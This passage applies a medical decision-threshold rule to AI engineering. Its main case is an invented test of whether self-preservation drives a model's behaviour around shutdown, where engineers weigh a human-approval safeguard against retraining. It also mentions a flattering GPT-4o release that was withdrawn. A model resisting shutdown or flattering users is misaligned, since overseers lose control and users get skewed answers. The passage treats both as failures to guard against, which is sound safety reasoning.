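Doctors and engineers often have to act before they know which explanations are right. Psychiatrists used chlorpromazine for eleven years before anyone linked such drugs to dopamine. If they had waited for an explanation, patients would have gone without an effective treatment for at least that long.

Autzen describes a rule that doctors can use for such decisions. It gives the probability above which treatment is worthwhile:

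T = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The greater the benefit compared with the harm, the less certain the doctor needs to be.

Engineers can apply the same rule to the invented shutdown example. Suppose they could require human approval before the model takes any action that affects its own operation. If the benefit of this safeguard when self-preservation plays a part is four times the harm when it doesn't, they should add the safeguard if the chance that self-preservation plays a part is above 20%. That chance was 38% after the first test, so they should add it. Investigators who had left out the combined explanation would have put the chance at 11% and decided against the safeguard.

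Retraining the model is slower and may cause new problems. If its benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%, so 38% isn't enough. The engineers could add the approval step immediately and run the second test before deciding about retraining. Waiting for a test makes sense only if one of its possible results would change the decision and waiting would do less harm than a wrong choice.

Chamberlin also warned that someone who keeps several hypotheses in mind may change course with every new piece of evidence. He thought a poorer policy followed consistently could work better than wavering between good ones. An engineer who reacted to each day's complaints about Claude in August 2025 might have restored a faulty update, because complaints rose the day after Anthropic removed it. Deciding in advance when to review a decision and what evidence would justify reversing it makes such swings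 less likely.

Acting quickly can also destroy evidence. OpenAI was right to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, even though undoing every change at once hid which ones had mattered. A developer who keeps a copy of the failed version, with its prompts and settings, can protect users first and then remove the changes from the copy one at a time and in combination.
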